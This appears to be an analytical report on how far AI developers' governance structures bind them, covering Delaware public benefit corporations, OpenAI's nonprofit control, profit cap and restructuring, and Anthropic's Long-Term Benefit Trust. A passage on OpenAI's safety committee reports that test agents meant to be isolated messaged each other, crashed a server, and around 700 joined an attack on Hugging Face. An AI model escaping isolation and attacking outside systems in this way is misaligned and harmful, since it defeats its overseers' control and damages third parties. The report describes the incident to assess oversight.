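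If the board delayed the release instead, the same rule would protect it from stockholders who wanted the $2 billion. The safe harbour therefore gives a careful board and a reckless one much the same protection, as long as both informed themselves before deciding.

Directors have a real but modest obligation to inform themselves before balancing the company's interests. A board that never asked for the test results would be in a weaker position, and the law firm Akerman advises PBC boards to record in their minutes how they weighed each interest. But directors who fail to balance those interests will rarely pay damages themselves. Unless they had a conflict of interest, the statute doesn't treat the failure as bad faith under the rules that let companies shield directors from damages.

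### The first court ruling

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but its Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, in a dispute about MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) set out the stockholders' account in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* By that account, MPower urgently needed money to meet a $17 million minimum cash balance. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million in a deal that would also let them convert the debt it owed them into shares, raising their stake to nearly 85%. The conversion price was a little over $2 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round, in 2021.

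Stockholders with more than half of the shares objected to the deal and asked for a vote. A committee of independent directors approved it without a stockholder vote, and a group with nearly 30% of the shares sued.

When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price for stockholders. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. He then dismissed the case under the safe harbour. The stockholders' complaint that the committee hadn't searched hard enough for a better offer concerned only their own financial interest. They argued too late that the committee had done no balancing at all, and they had never asked to inspect the company's records for evidence. Cook likened the sound-judgment condition to the test for corporate waste, under which a transaction is waste only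 if the company received "nothing whatsoever for what it gave".

The status thus helped directors defeat investors' complaint about money, and nobody in the case asked the court to protect the students. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that informed and disinterested PBC boards should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, also worked on Anthropic's share offering.

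No Delaware court had enforced the balancing duty before this case, and Cook didn't enforce it either. He left open whether courts should review sales of control more strictly. A stockholder might have a stronger case if they obtained the board's minutes before suing and found no mention of the public benefit in them.

### What the status lets a board refuse

Cook's ruling supports the main argument for PBC status, that it lets a board turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, made this argument in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published six days before Anthropic's listing. His example was Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. A PBC board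 could have weighed the public interest too. By the same reasoning, the board of an AI company that is a PBC could reject a rich buyer that planned to remove its safeguards.

Ordinary boards have slightly more freedom than the example suggests. Delaware courts generally let directors refuse a takeover bid if they haven't decided to sell and honestly think the company is worth more. Courts also rarely second-guess everyday business decisions, so a conventional company could justify delaying a dangerous model by citing the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow a disaster.

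Directors of ordinary corporations get into legal trouble when they admit to putting other people ahead of stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified advertising site, whose controlling owners had said they wanted to protect its community-minded culture. PBC directors can give such reasons openly, which helps a board that already wants to refuse a bid but doesn't force an unwilling board to refuse. At Anthropic, PBC status may add little protection against a hostile bid, because the co-founders control 50.1% of the general vote.

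Many US states give directors of ordinary companies similar freedom to consider employees and communities when they sell the business. Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita examined more than a hundred sales to private equity firms under those laws and found that boards had bargained for stockholders, and often for executives, but had obtained very little for anyone else. PBC directors might behave differently, since they have a duty to balance interests and a stated mission. But stockholders still elect them in most cases, and only stockholders can sue them. In November 2026, Tallarita discussed Anthropic's prospectus with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, including what would make a safety commitment durable.

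### Who decides what counts as benefit

Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes comments from the company's trustees, and it goes further than the law requires because Anthropic has made it public and promises a new one every year. But Anthropic defines success itself, under five headings. Two concern AI safety, and the others cover democracy and global stability, prosperity, and the sharing of AI's benefits. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, cites protein design, the response to an Ebola outbreak and more than 33,000 serious software flaws that Claude helped people find.

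These benefits may be large, but most grow as more people use Claude, so a report that counts them will tend to favour releasing a model over holding it back. Anthropic's founders also believe that the company can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who worked on its structure. They may be right, but a board that believes this can treat almost any profitable release as serving the mission. The balance the statute requires may therefore involve no sacrifice.

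Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the AP that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their guardrails as they faced more competition, including from open Chinese models that answer almost anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus already played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who gets to say no when mission and profit collide. The PBC statute lets the board say no but does not require it to.

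### How a company can leave

When the Delaware General Assembly created the PBC in 2013, it required holders of 90% of each class of stock to approve an existing company's conversion into one, and a two-thirds vote to convert back. It lowered the 90% requirement to two-thirds in 2015 and abolished both special votes in 2020. Now the board proposes either change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, as with most other changes to a company's certificate of incorporation.

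The 2020 change made it much easier for established companies to become public benefit corporations, and Veeva Systems, a listed software company, did so the following year. But it also weakened the promise made by companies that already had that status. Before 2020, stockholders with 35% of the votes could block a company from giving it up. Now they would need half, unless the company's certificate of incorporation requires a larger majority for the change.

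The clearest example of an AI developer giving up public benefit corporation status is xAI. It incorporated in 2023 under Nevada's version of the law, with the stated aim of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment", as The Decoder reported at the time. Nevada law called for a yearly public report on that impact, but xAI never published one, according to an article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

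xAI gave up the status on 9 May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. It made no announcement. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation, and so did Musk's own lawyer in a court filing against OpenAI. The change became widely known only in August 2025, after a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the state records and CNBC reported on them. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* also covered the story.

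xAI seems to have suffered no consequences for giving up its PBC status apart from some bad publicity. The move was lawful, and Musk controlled the company, so stockholders were never likely to revolt. When the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue xAI in 2025 over gas turbines at its Memphis data centre, it relied on the Clean Air Act, which lets members of the public enforce pollution limits. PBC status would not have given the NAACP such a right.

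### What a stronger certificate could add

The statute sets a minimum, but a company could write stricter terms into its certificate or contracts. The table applies the five tests to the Delaware default and gives one possible improvement for each.

| Test | Delaware default | What a developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| What does the developer lose? | Possibly a court order against a decision; directors rarely pay damages | A clause that treats failure to balance as bad faith, which would expose directors to damages |
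| What triggers the loss? | A failure to balance three unranked interests | A ban on releasing a model before it passes named tests |
| Who judges? | The board, then a court that defers to it | An outside standard or certifier for the benefit report |
| Who can enforce? | Holders of 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed | A contract that lets an outside body sue |
| Who can change the terms? | The board and a majority of the voting shares | A higher vote, or the consent of an independent holder of special shares |

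The ban on early release would do most to turn the company's permission to put safety first into an obligation, because a court could enforce it without deciding how much safety is worth. It could also tie the company to a bad test. The higher vote requirement is the easiest addition to protect. Under Delaware law, if a company's certificate of incorporation requires 80% approval for some change, stockholders can remove that requirement only with 80% approval.

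## What did OpenAI's nonprofit control and profit cap bind it to?

OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, so it had no stockholders who could vote to loosen its terms. When its leaders later wanted investors' money, they kept the nonprofit and put a for-profit company under its control. They also limited what investors could earn and published a pledge to help a safer rival.

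### A charity in charge of a company

By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to pay for computing power and researchers. Musk wanted to control it, the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. A year later the remaining leaders created OpenAI LP, a partnership that employed most of the staff. OpenAI (2019) announced that the nonprofit's board would control the partnership and that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to the Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

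This agreement had legal force, but it mostly protected the board's freedom to put safety ahead of profit, since an investor who had signed it would have struggled to sue over that choice. It did little to stop the board from giving up safety for profit, because investors had little reason to complain and the public had no contract to sue on.

The nonprofit's directors owed a legal duty to its mission. But they chose their own successors, so neither investors nor the public could vote them out. Enforcing the duty fell mainly to state attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. In OpenAI's case, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state,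 where OpenAI has its headquarters.

### The cap on investors' returns

First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. In an example from TechCrunch, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after earning $1 billion.

The cap took nothing away from a developer that broke a safety promise. Instead it reduced G, the gain from breaking one, at least for investors. Suppose a rushed release would double the value of that $10 million investor's holding:

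| Value of the holding, ignoring the cap | Investor's gain from the release | Nonprofit's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from $50 million to $100 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| Rises from $600 million to $1.2 billion | $400 million | $200 million |
| Rises from $2 billion to $4 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |

Until OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, its first investors therefore had as much reason to hurry as investors in any other company. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and in 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post. A cap that low would limit investors' returns much sooner.

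The cap could also rise. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the 100-fold cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. The public was supposed to benefit from any returns above the cap but had no say in setting it.

### The pledge to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

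OpenAI pledged to give up its main business to help a value-aligned competitor that was close to AGI, which few companies have promised to do. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI, and it loses nothing by deciding that no rival qualifies. Investors accepted in the 2019 agreements that the pledge might wipe out their returns, which made it easier to keep, but the agreements gave no rival a right to demand help.

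The two-year condition no longer looks hard to meet. Altman told Time in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system he would call AGI. If he is right, rivals with similarly capable models probably have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could still avoid acting on the pledge by concluding that no rival would build AGI before it did, or that none was careful enough to deserve its help.

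OpenAI left the pledge out of a new set of principles in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. But the Charter, with the pledge intact, was still on OpenAI's website in September, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the company's restructuring. Taking the Charter down would now be risky because OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the two states require the company to publish it (California) and use its principles to carry out the mission (Delaware). The agreements did not make the pledge's terms less vague.

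### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote on the decision. Stokel-Walker recounts that four days later Altman was returning and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The directors legally controlled a company whose value lay mostly in its staff, who could leave. Many employees held shares in OpenAI's future profits. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy some of those shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. An employee who had expected to sell $1 million of shares that winter might get nothing if the company fell apart.

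Microsoft made leaving much less risky for OpenAI's employees. It had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held a licence to its technology. By Monday 20 November it had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised a job for every employee. Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the board, even though they had agreed that the mission came first.

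The directors could have kept Altman out, but they would then have controlled a company with few employees, while its former staff continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had authority over them. That could easily have been worse for safety than bringing him back. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the staff letter. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have been close to what the Charter describes, but the companies did not merge.

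The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, and had done so because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the breakdown in trust may be hard to separate from safety concerns.

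Still, the board wasn't trying to stop a dangerous model. If it could have shown employees a failed safety test, more of them might have sided with it. But they would have had the same shares to lose and the same jobs available at Microsoft.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors soon tied their funding to OpenAI adopting a more conventional structure. Those who put $6.6 billion into the company in October 2024 could ask for it back if it didn't convert within two years. An investment of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese firm SoftBank in 2025 could shrink by as much as half if the restructuring wasn't complete by the end of that year. These terms penalised OpenAI for keeping its old structure, and they put far more money at stake than any safety promise had.

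OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, hired an investment bank to help, and coordinated with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice credits this decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, though former employees and charities had also campaigned against the plan.

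This is strong evidence that outsiders can stop a developer from loosening its own terms. The attorneys general had an unusual advantage, because OpenAI needed them not to object. A lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring past the investors' deadlines and cost the company billions of dollars.

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion.

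In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that if investors spent the whole sum on new shares, the foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. Stokel-Walker still gave the stake as 26% in November, citing OpenAI's description of its structure.

Whether the foundation gained by giving up the cap depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose, for illustration, that investors and employees were paid first and could have collected $1 trillion in total before reaching their caps.

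| Total that OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement gives the foundation wealth it can spend now. The old one would have been better for the foundation if AI made OpenAI richer than any company in history, which was the possibility the cap was meant for.

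### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings set out her conditions in a Statement of No Objection, and Bonta signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and judged the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, but still contrary to the charitable mission.

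| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, through special Class N shares | The foundation's board may give up those shares |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests | The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues" |
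| Releases | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds | The contract giving the committee its right of approval is not public |
| Separation of the boards | The committee's chair, and within a year one more director, sit only on the foundation's board | Everyone else can sit on both |
| Major changes | The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets | Mostly the same people sit on both sides of the request |
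| Notice | The foundation tells California at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | California can object but has no automatic veto |

The rule on safety decisions is the most important departure from an ordinary PBC, whose directors must weigh profit too. A breach would be hard to prove, though, because it would depend on what the director had considered. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that a fast release would do that by curing diseases sooner or by keeping a less careful company from taking the lead.

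*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the description of its mission in its tax filing for 2024. But the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring left unchanged. The tax filing therefore probably has no effect on what directors must do, though the change may reflect OpenAI's priorities.

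### What the states can do about a breach

The memorandum sets no fine. If OpenAI broke its terms, Bonta could go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI has accepted, and presumably ask a judge to order the company to comply. He also kept his ordinary powers over charities, including the power to investigate them and sue directors who misuse charitable assets. His promise not to object to the restructuring depended on accurate information from OpenAI, so he might be able to challenge the restructuring if that information proved false.

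OpenAI can't end the memorandum without California's written consent, which makes it much harder to escape than a safety policy that a developer's board can rewrite. The 21 days' notice would give the state time to seek a court order before the foundation gave up its control, and California can hire experts to review the change at the foundation's expense. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no event that should have triggered the notice. The next event to trigger it may be OpenAI's share offering, which its finance chief has said will come in 2027 or sooner.

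The states had more leverage before the restructuring than they do now, because a judge would be very reluctant to unwind it after investors had put in another $122 billion. California's attorney general might also worry that pushing OpenAI very hard would lose the state jobs. In the memorandum, OpenAI said that it generated thousands of jobs in California and promised to keep its headquarters there, subject to its boards' legal duties.

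Bonta has nevertheless been willing to take OpenAI to court. He opened an investigation after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He then served a subpoena in September 2026, announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). These accusations do little to test the 2025 conditions, because a state can make them against a company that has never signed a memorandum.

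### Musk's attempt to enforce the original promises

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued as a donor. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, both men removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled. OpenAI replied that his donations had no conditions attached and that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, his own company.

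The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims as "untimely" (Fortune, 2026). She also dismissed his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

Musk had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the breach. He argued that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, in a deal he said removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit had existed since 2019. According to the Daily Journal, Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case before trial because the date was a disputed fact for the jury. The jury decided only whether Musk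 had sued in time, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke its founding promises or whether Musk's gifts created a trust.

The outcome shows how hard it is for a donor to challenge a company that changes gradually. If he sues after the first step, the company can say that nothing important has changed, but if he waits until something has, he may be too late. An attorney general has more time, since California law allows ten years for a suit to enforce a charitable trust.

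### How the safety committee has used its powers

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first, Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair and the board gave it the power to delay releases.

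Kolter testified at Musk's trial that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for more data had caused other delays and that nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony partly counters the claim by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

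OpenAI hasn't said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If the committee held up a model for three days when no rival was about to launch, the company gave up very little by agreeing. A two-month delay while rivals were racing to launch would be much better evidence that the committee can bind the company. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

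OpenAI was still testing the model behind the Hugging Face attack, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain pieced together the events that led up to it. On 27 June OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

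The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have stepped in sooner if it had known about the earlier escapes. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee about them. The company later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

Committee members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If he meant that literally, the committee relies on the people it is supposed to oversee for its information.

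### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the new structure. Only Kolter and Paul Christiano do not. To dismiss a company director, those two would need the votes of four of the other nine, who would be voting against someone they work with on both boards. Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July 2026 run banks that are OpenAI customers.

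Some overlap is defensible because directors who sit on both boards know the business and may be better at judging how staff and investors will react to a decision. The 2023 board was more independent of the company's investors, but it badly misjudged that reaction. However, overlap also makes the foundation less likely to refuse the company anything. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offered stronger protection than earlier proposals, but that for directors in this position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

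Having a separate committee chair reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Kolter, the chair, can attend all of the company board's meetings and must receive any safety information its directors get, but he has no vote. Altman or someone he designates still makes the ordinary decision to release a model, so the committee has to notice a problem and intervene.

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second foundation-only director. The foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and he then founded a research group in the same field. He also advises the US government on AI. In that job he is to recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

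*OpenAI Report Card* treats Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum that the memorandum required, but OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone much less likely to cause it trouble. On the day he joined, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A company that planned to ignore its safety committee would have more to fear from such a member than one that planned to listen, so appointing him was a somewhat costly signal. He can't outvote nine colleagues, but if he resigned in protest, staff and regulators would probably notice.

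Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the committee that way, because OpenAI hasn't published the reasons for the two delays or the contract that gives the committee the right to approve the company's decisions.

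## How much power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

Paul Christiano was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) before he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The trust has a similar role to the foundation, but its trustees elect only four of Anthropic's seven directors and own no stock in the company.

### A stockholder that doesn't want money

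In an ordinary company the stockholders elect the directors, and most stockholders want a return. A director who keeps delaying profitable products for the public's sake may lose the seat at the next election, and public benefit corporation status doesn't prevent that. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder with no financial interest in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023 it issued the trust a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors.

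The LTBT is a purpose trust, which pursues an aim. Most private trusts instead hold property for particular people, who can sue trustees that misuse it. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must therefore balance the two, much as the directors do, and are not required to put safety first. Anthropic also chose not to make the LTBT a charitable trust, so a state attorney general would probably have much less authority over it than over OpenAI's foundation.

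The trustees can replace a director simply because they no longer trust that director's judgement, whereas a bond or a fine takes effect only after a specified event. If the company refused to recognise the replacement, the trust could go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has a fast procedure for deciding who holds a board seat.

The drawback of this arrangement is that a developer that releases a dangerous model loses nothing unless the trustees notice and decide to act.

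### Gaining a majority and losing it

Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the design, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, said that the trust would elect a growing share of the board as time passed and the company raised money. It would elect a majority within four years, by 2027.

The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It had already chosen Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, joined in early 2026. On 14 April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, which gave its directors a majority on the board.

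The majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps left the board on 22 May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when a LessWrong user called loops described the company's governance in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). The board then had three directors from the trust and three others: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

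The certificate of incorporation in force at the time gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei could have cast the deciding vote to release it. The trust's directors therefore had a majority for only about five weeks of the roughly eight months after the trust gained the right to one.

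The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat. They may have struggled to find someone with the right experience and no conflicts of interest, since loops suspects that Kreps left because of one. But filling the seat was the trust's job, and an empty seat on an evenly divided board greatly benefits the chief executive.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic rearranged its stock for its listing in November 2026. It now has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

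| Class | Who holds it | What they can vote on | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
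| T | The LTBT (one share) | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors the trust doesn't choose. The co-founders can win that vote on their own, so they and the trust together choose the whole board. Selling more Class A stock doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1% of the vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that if a majority of the continuing founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. Public investors could therefore decide an election only if there were no such majority.

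Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, all of it non-voting. Dario Amodei also has some votes beyond his part in the founders' company, because two charities irrevocably gave him the right to vote their shares (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

The trust isn't entirely free to choose its four directors. One of the four seats requires an additional approval, presumably from someone outside the trust, since the trust's own vote is already necessary. If the trustees and whoever gives that approval disagreed about the right person, the seat might stay empty. The trust could still fill the other three seats as it liked, but three out of seven isn't a majority, and the board would again be evenly split.

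Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size whose members serve staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL. An investor who wanted to take over the company would then need to win elections in successive years. Mowshowitz expects the LTBT to run Anthropic from that point.

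The staggered terms could also limit the trust's power to remove directors. Delaware law normally lets stockholders remove a director without giving a reason, but if the board is staggered, they need a cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the company's certificate sets a different rule. Unless Anthropic's certificate does so for the trust's seats, the trustees could lose their ability to dismiss a director over a disagreement about safety just when they had gained more influence over the board than anyone else.

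### What the trustees could do about a dangerous model

If the trustees think a model Anthropic plans to release is unsafe, they can't directly forbid the release. As Popular AI points out, Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees can advise the company and choose who oversees it.

First they would need to know about the model. Under the September certificate, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions. Loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Neither covers an ordinary release to customers. The notice gives the trust time to talk to its directors, but no veto.

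If those directors agreed with the trustees, they could vote for a delay. Otherwise, the trustees would have to replace all four, since they would need every one of those seats to outvote the other three directors. They would have three weeks to find four qualified people, one of whom would need the extra approval. The new board could then order the chief executive to wait, or dismiss him. It would be in roughly the same position as OpenAI's board in November 2023, with full legal authority over a company whose staff could walk out.

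The trust is better suited to disagreements that develop slowly. If management had been careless about testing for a year, the trustees could change the board one seat at a time, and managers who expected that might be more careful. Directors are also well placed to notice carelessness. Narasimhan and Liddell, both from the trust's side, made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the October filing.

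The trustees have one direct veto, which comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework from which the company removed its promise to pause. Rohan Sharma, an adviser on AI standards, described it in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), an opinion piece for Fortune. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a report on a model's risks is good enough and whether the plans based on it can go ahead. But both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk.

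This rule covers the excuse that a company in a race is most likely to use. If three rivals were selling models that could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic might argue that a fourth would hardly matter. It would then need the trustees' agreement to proceed. The trustees could refuse without replacing any directors or worrying about a tie on the board.

But management writes the report, so it has some control over whether the argument looks central or incidental. It could present the same decision as resting mainly on the company's own safeguards, and then it wouldn't need the trust's approval. The board can also amend the policy. Under the 2023 version, it only had to consult the trust first. If that is still the rule, the board could remove the veto even if the trustees objected, though it would be taking a risk, because the trustees could respond by replacing most of the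 board.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. This is true for risk reports of this kind, but the trust can stop most other decisions only by persuading or replacing directors.

Those directors would also have to consider that a long delay could cost Anthropic financing as well as sales. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fell due in the 12 months after September 2026, and Rijo found that Google could tie part of its funding to revenue targets. The trustees have no shares to lose, but they would be choosing directors for a company with very large financial obligations.

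### The promise of a failsafe

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and described a failsafe that would let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities would rise as the trust's power grew.

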